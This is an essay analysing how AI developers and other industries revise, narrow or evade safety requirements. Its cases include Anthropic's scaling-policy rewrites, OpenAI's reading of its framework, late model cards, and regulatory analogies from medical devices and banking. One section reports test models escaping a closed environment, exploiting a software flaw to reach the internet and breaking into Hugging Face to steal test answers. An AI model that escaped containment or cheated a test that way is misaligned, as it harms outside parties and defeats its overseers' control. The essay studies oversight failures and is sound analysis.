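On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for models clearly more capable than Opus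 4.5. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The judgement may well have been right, but Anthropic had a reason to prefer it, because a different one would have triggered a demanding requirement.

Crossing the remaining threshold for automated research now places much lighter demands on Anthropic, and the company declared in November 2026 that it had crossed it, which fits the argument about incentives. Before the rewrite, version 2.2 required at least enough security to stop theft by states at a similar threshold, and Anthropic expected to have to make a safety case as well. The definitions differ, so the progress Anthropic reported might not have met the old threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have needed that security before deploying such a model, unless it invoked an exception concerning competitors.

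#### Was it a broken promise?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it was. People had decided whether to support Anthropic or work there partly based on the belief that it would pause. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He later said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. The policy had always allowed amendments, but according to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that it bound the company.

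Neither critic wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. thezvi gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, and promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic later paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. The delay in pre-training that began in November 2026 could become such a case.

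GovAI's two researchers at first reacted badly to the change, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They became more positive after studying the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, and because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and then using the exception for competitors. However, they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

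Their comparison is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. It is weaker as a defence of how the company reached that point, because by 2026 Anthropic had already benefited from more than two years of trust in the old policy. Dropping an unworkable promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, but either way people have less reason to trust the next promise.

### Reading the rule narrowly

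A company can also leave a requirement's wording unchanged and decide that it does not apply. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research, before the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

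*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without those safeguards. If true, this would have broken California's SB 53 as well as the company's policy. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card.

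Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cyberattacks and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level on cyberattacks but treated it as High anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but it took the absence of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards out. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have required the safeguards.

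The other problem is that OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card that came out with the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. Every rule has gaps that somebody must fill, and Anthropic's policy also lets its own officers decide what an unclear passage means. If OpenAI had published the same interpretation a month earlier, critics would have had less reason to suspect the company of choosing it to suit the model.

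The allegation remains unproven. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court ruling would be useful even if OpenAI won, because it would show how much freedom the law gives a company to interpret its own promises.

### Releasing before the paperwork

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and within days to anyone with a free account. It was then among the most capable models in the world. Google did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. That document was six pages long and contained little information about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller one on 28 April.

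Google and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. Google explained that this release was "experimental". It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its international commitments on AI safety. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments.

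The missing document mattered because outsiders could not tell what Google had found. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. That result did not require Google to withhold the model, but people had been using the model for several weeks before the public learned about it.

Labelling the model "experimental" put it in a stage with lighter duties without limiting who could use it. By contrast, a new British bank in mobilisation operates under a cap on deposits. An AI company could similarly limit an experimental release to, say, 10,000 users for 30 days.

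SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the time a new model is deployed, so a similar delay could be illegal in California. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might claim that exemption for an experimental release, but the claim would be hard to defend for a free app that anyone can open.

The law has not ended such disputes. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported another complaint from the Midas Project. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. If that is right, the public again got access to models before the evidence about their risks was published.

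### Borrowing an earlier approval

The DePuy ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling it in the United States in 2005. The company used the 510(k) route and did not have to run a clinical trial first.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the comparisons behind the ASR XL hip's clearance back more than five decades, through 95 devices. The chain ended with metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type that surgeons had largely given up in favour of metal on plastic. Some of the devices in between resembled one part of the ASR XL and some resembled another, so the FDA could find each part familiar even though nobody had tested the combination in patients.

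As the metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in August 2010, after selling about 93,000 of them worldwide. British records showed that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. The British standard at the time was no more than one in ten within ten years.

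Metal-on-metal hips belonged to Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. When Congress created the system in 1976, it let older types of Class III device keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. The FDA did not do so for these hips until 2016. DePuy therefore followed the rules, and the fault lay in a temporary exception that lasted 40 years.

An AI developer can have the same problem if it tests a new model only when that model is much more capable than the previous one. Anthropic avoided this in version 2.2 of its policy by comparing each new model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the scale of training with improvements in method. If each model doubled that figure, the second new model would need an assessment. If Anthropic had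 compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, every increase would have been twofold, and the company could have gone on indefinitely without a full assessment.

### Choosing the gatekeeper

Countrywide was the largest mortgage lender in the United States when it changed regulators in March 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve had supervised the parent company. Countrywide turned the bank into a savings institution, which moved both to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a regulator that specialised in mortgage lenders.

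There was a reasonable case for having one specialist regulator, but the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it gained from attracting a large one. Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator. Within a year of moving to the OTS, Countrywide had been forced by heavy mortgage losses to agree to a sale to Bank of America.

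Countrywide's switch to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007 shows that a firm could choose its supervisor when strict supervision mattered most. The switch does not explain Countrywide's collapse, because the company had already made many of its worst loans under its old regulators. In 2010, Congress abolished the OTS and made it much harder for a bank to change regulators while under a serious enforcement order.

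*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, gives better evidence that the choice of regulator matters. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Since the bank does not choose who comes next, differences between their ratings reflect the examiners more than the bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did.

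#### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, the maker of a high-risk medical device picks and pays a private certifier, known as a notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany to certify the quality system for its breast implants. PIP then filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

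TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or test the implants. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

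There is no evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it expected weak checks. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Under newer EU rules, certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

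Those rules would have made PIP's fraud harder, but manufacturers still choose their certifiers, as AI developers in Illinois will choose their auditors.

### Moving the deadline

The PIP scandal helped persuade the EU to adopt a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Devices certified under the old law could stay on the market for a transitional period, which was due to end in May 2024. Makers had to get new certificates by then or stop selling them.

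As the deadline approached, most device makers did not have a certificate. By October 2022, the European Commission had counted 8,120 applications under the new rules but only 1,990 certificates. There were too few certifiers, and many makers had applied late. If the EU had kept to the deadline, hospitals could have lost thousands of products, most of them probably safe. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and to the end of 2028 for the others.

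To get the extension, a maker had to apply for its new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a certifier by September of that year. It also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device could not pose an unacceptable risk. These conditions kept makers moving towards the requirement. Without them, a maker could have done nothing for three more years and then asked for another extension.

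Even so, some high-risk devices may stay on sale for a decade after the EU decided the old checks were inadequate. The extension also disadvantaged makers that had paid for new certificates on time, since their slower competitors could put off the expense. A maker that expects extensions has less reason to prepare for the next deadline, which makes another shortage and extension more likely.

The EU's delay to the AI Act's data requirements carries the same danger. Unlike the older medical devices, however, few of the AI systems that gained time had passed an earlier gate. Transitional periods for crypto firms had a similar weakness.

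### Using what the gate does not cover

A company that cannot yet release a model can often use it internally. This immediately brings many of the model's benefits, such as faster research, and some of its dangers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke out of a closed test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

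California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026 (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards that it puts in its public models, and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

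Removing a model's refusals for a test is not reckless in itself, but a developer that does so needs stronger containment and monitoring to replace that safeguard. The state says these were missing.

OpenAI's framework did cover part of this use, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and that level calls for safeguards against misbehaviour. In February the company had exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from those safeguards on the grounds that it lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models behind the attack clearly had that autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

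Several safety experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, which would have required a halt to development. Johnston thought this was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review. The restrictions on Astra followed in August.

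SB 53 leaves a larger gap than the framework, because the summaries of internal risks it requires may reach the state after months of use. Hugging Face was not a customer and had agreed to no terms, yet it was harmed by a test that took place before any release.

A gate could cover internal use without stopping ordinary research. It might let a small team run a new model on isolated machines but require a containment test before the model can write and run code across the company. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came close to this.

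### Invoking a rival

Some rules let a developer proceed without meeting the requirement if a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a very narrow exception of this kind, which GovAI describes as a clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. The new version said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

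Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to a danger that already existed. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

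A calculation shows the appeal and the weakness of such a clause. Suppose five developers with weak safeguards each create an independent 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8 per cent. That developer might lose its customers to the other four for a modest gain in safety.

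But each of the five can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others, and if they all act on that argument, the total stays at 9.6 per cent. The clause also depends on one company's view of another's safeguards, which it usually cannot inspect. A developer that wants to go ahead has a reason to judge those safeguards inadequate.

Anthropic never had to announce that it was using the clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy reversed the starting point. Before, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them because of a rival. Now it begins with more modest ones and promises to do more in certain circumstances:

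| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
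| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic must also have "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before either promise applies, so it can continue if it is uncertain. Anthropic says it would consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders cannot enforce that or easily test it.

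An exit clause would be harder to abuse if someone other than the developer decided when it applied. A regulator or an evaluator with access to several companies could judge whether a rival's safeguards were really weaker. The clause could also expire after a few months unless that body renewed it.

### Telling a justified revision from an evasion

Four questions help judge a change to a gate. Did the evidence change? Did the organisation announce the change before it reached the threshold? Who approved it? Did actual protection fall? The table applies them to four of the cases.

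| Change | New evidence about the danger? | Announced in time? | Approved by | Did protection fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's insider exception, May 2025 | None cited; the company gave new reasoning | Eight days before it announced the safeguards | Its own board | On paper, yes; in practice, unknown |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Only that tests were ambiguous | Before it declared any higher threshold met, but with one close | Its own board | Not at once, but later requirements became weaker |
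| OpenAI's reading of its framework, February 2026 | Substitute tests found no long-range autonomy | No, it came with the release | OpenAI | Disputed |
| The EU's extension for older devices, March 2023 | No, only about the shortage of certifiers | 14 months before the deadline | The European Parliament and member states | Older devices kept weaker checks for longer |

The first question is whether the company has new evidence about the danger. It may learn that a model is less dangerous than it feared, or that a different safeguard works better, and either is a good reason to change a requirement. Learning that the safeguard is expensive, or that a rival has none, does not change the danger. These facts can still justify a change, but the company should then say that it is accepting more risk. Anthropic came fairly close to saying so in version 3.0, where it wrote that it could not commit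 to its own recommendations unilaterally.

Announcing a rule change early matters because a company has less reason to weaken a rule when it does not yet know whether it will fail the test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day. Neither version set a minimum notice period.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. At the same time, it extended the limit to six months. Because Anthropic volunteered the failure and explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests, outsiders could judge whether the extension was justified or the company was excusing itself.

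Approval by a board is better than approval by the manager whose launch is at stake, but a board also answers for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer, but it cannot veto a change to the policy. The EU's extension had to pass a parliament and a council of governments, in public, and neither would have gained from selling the devices.

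Whether the safeguards themselves weakened matters most and is the hardest question for an outsider to answer. A change in a company's written rules doesn't always change its safeguards, which can also weaken while the rules stay the same. To find out, someone has to compare the company's practices before and after the change. For the May 2025 amendment, that would mean counting the employees who fell under the new exception and checking whether any control on their access to the weights had weakened.
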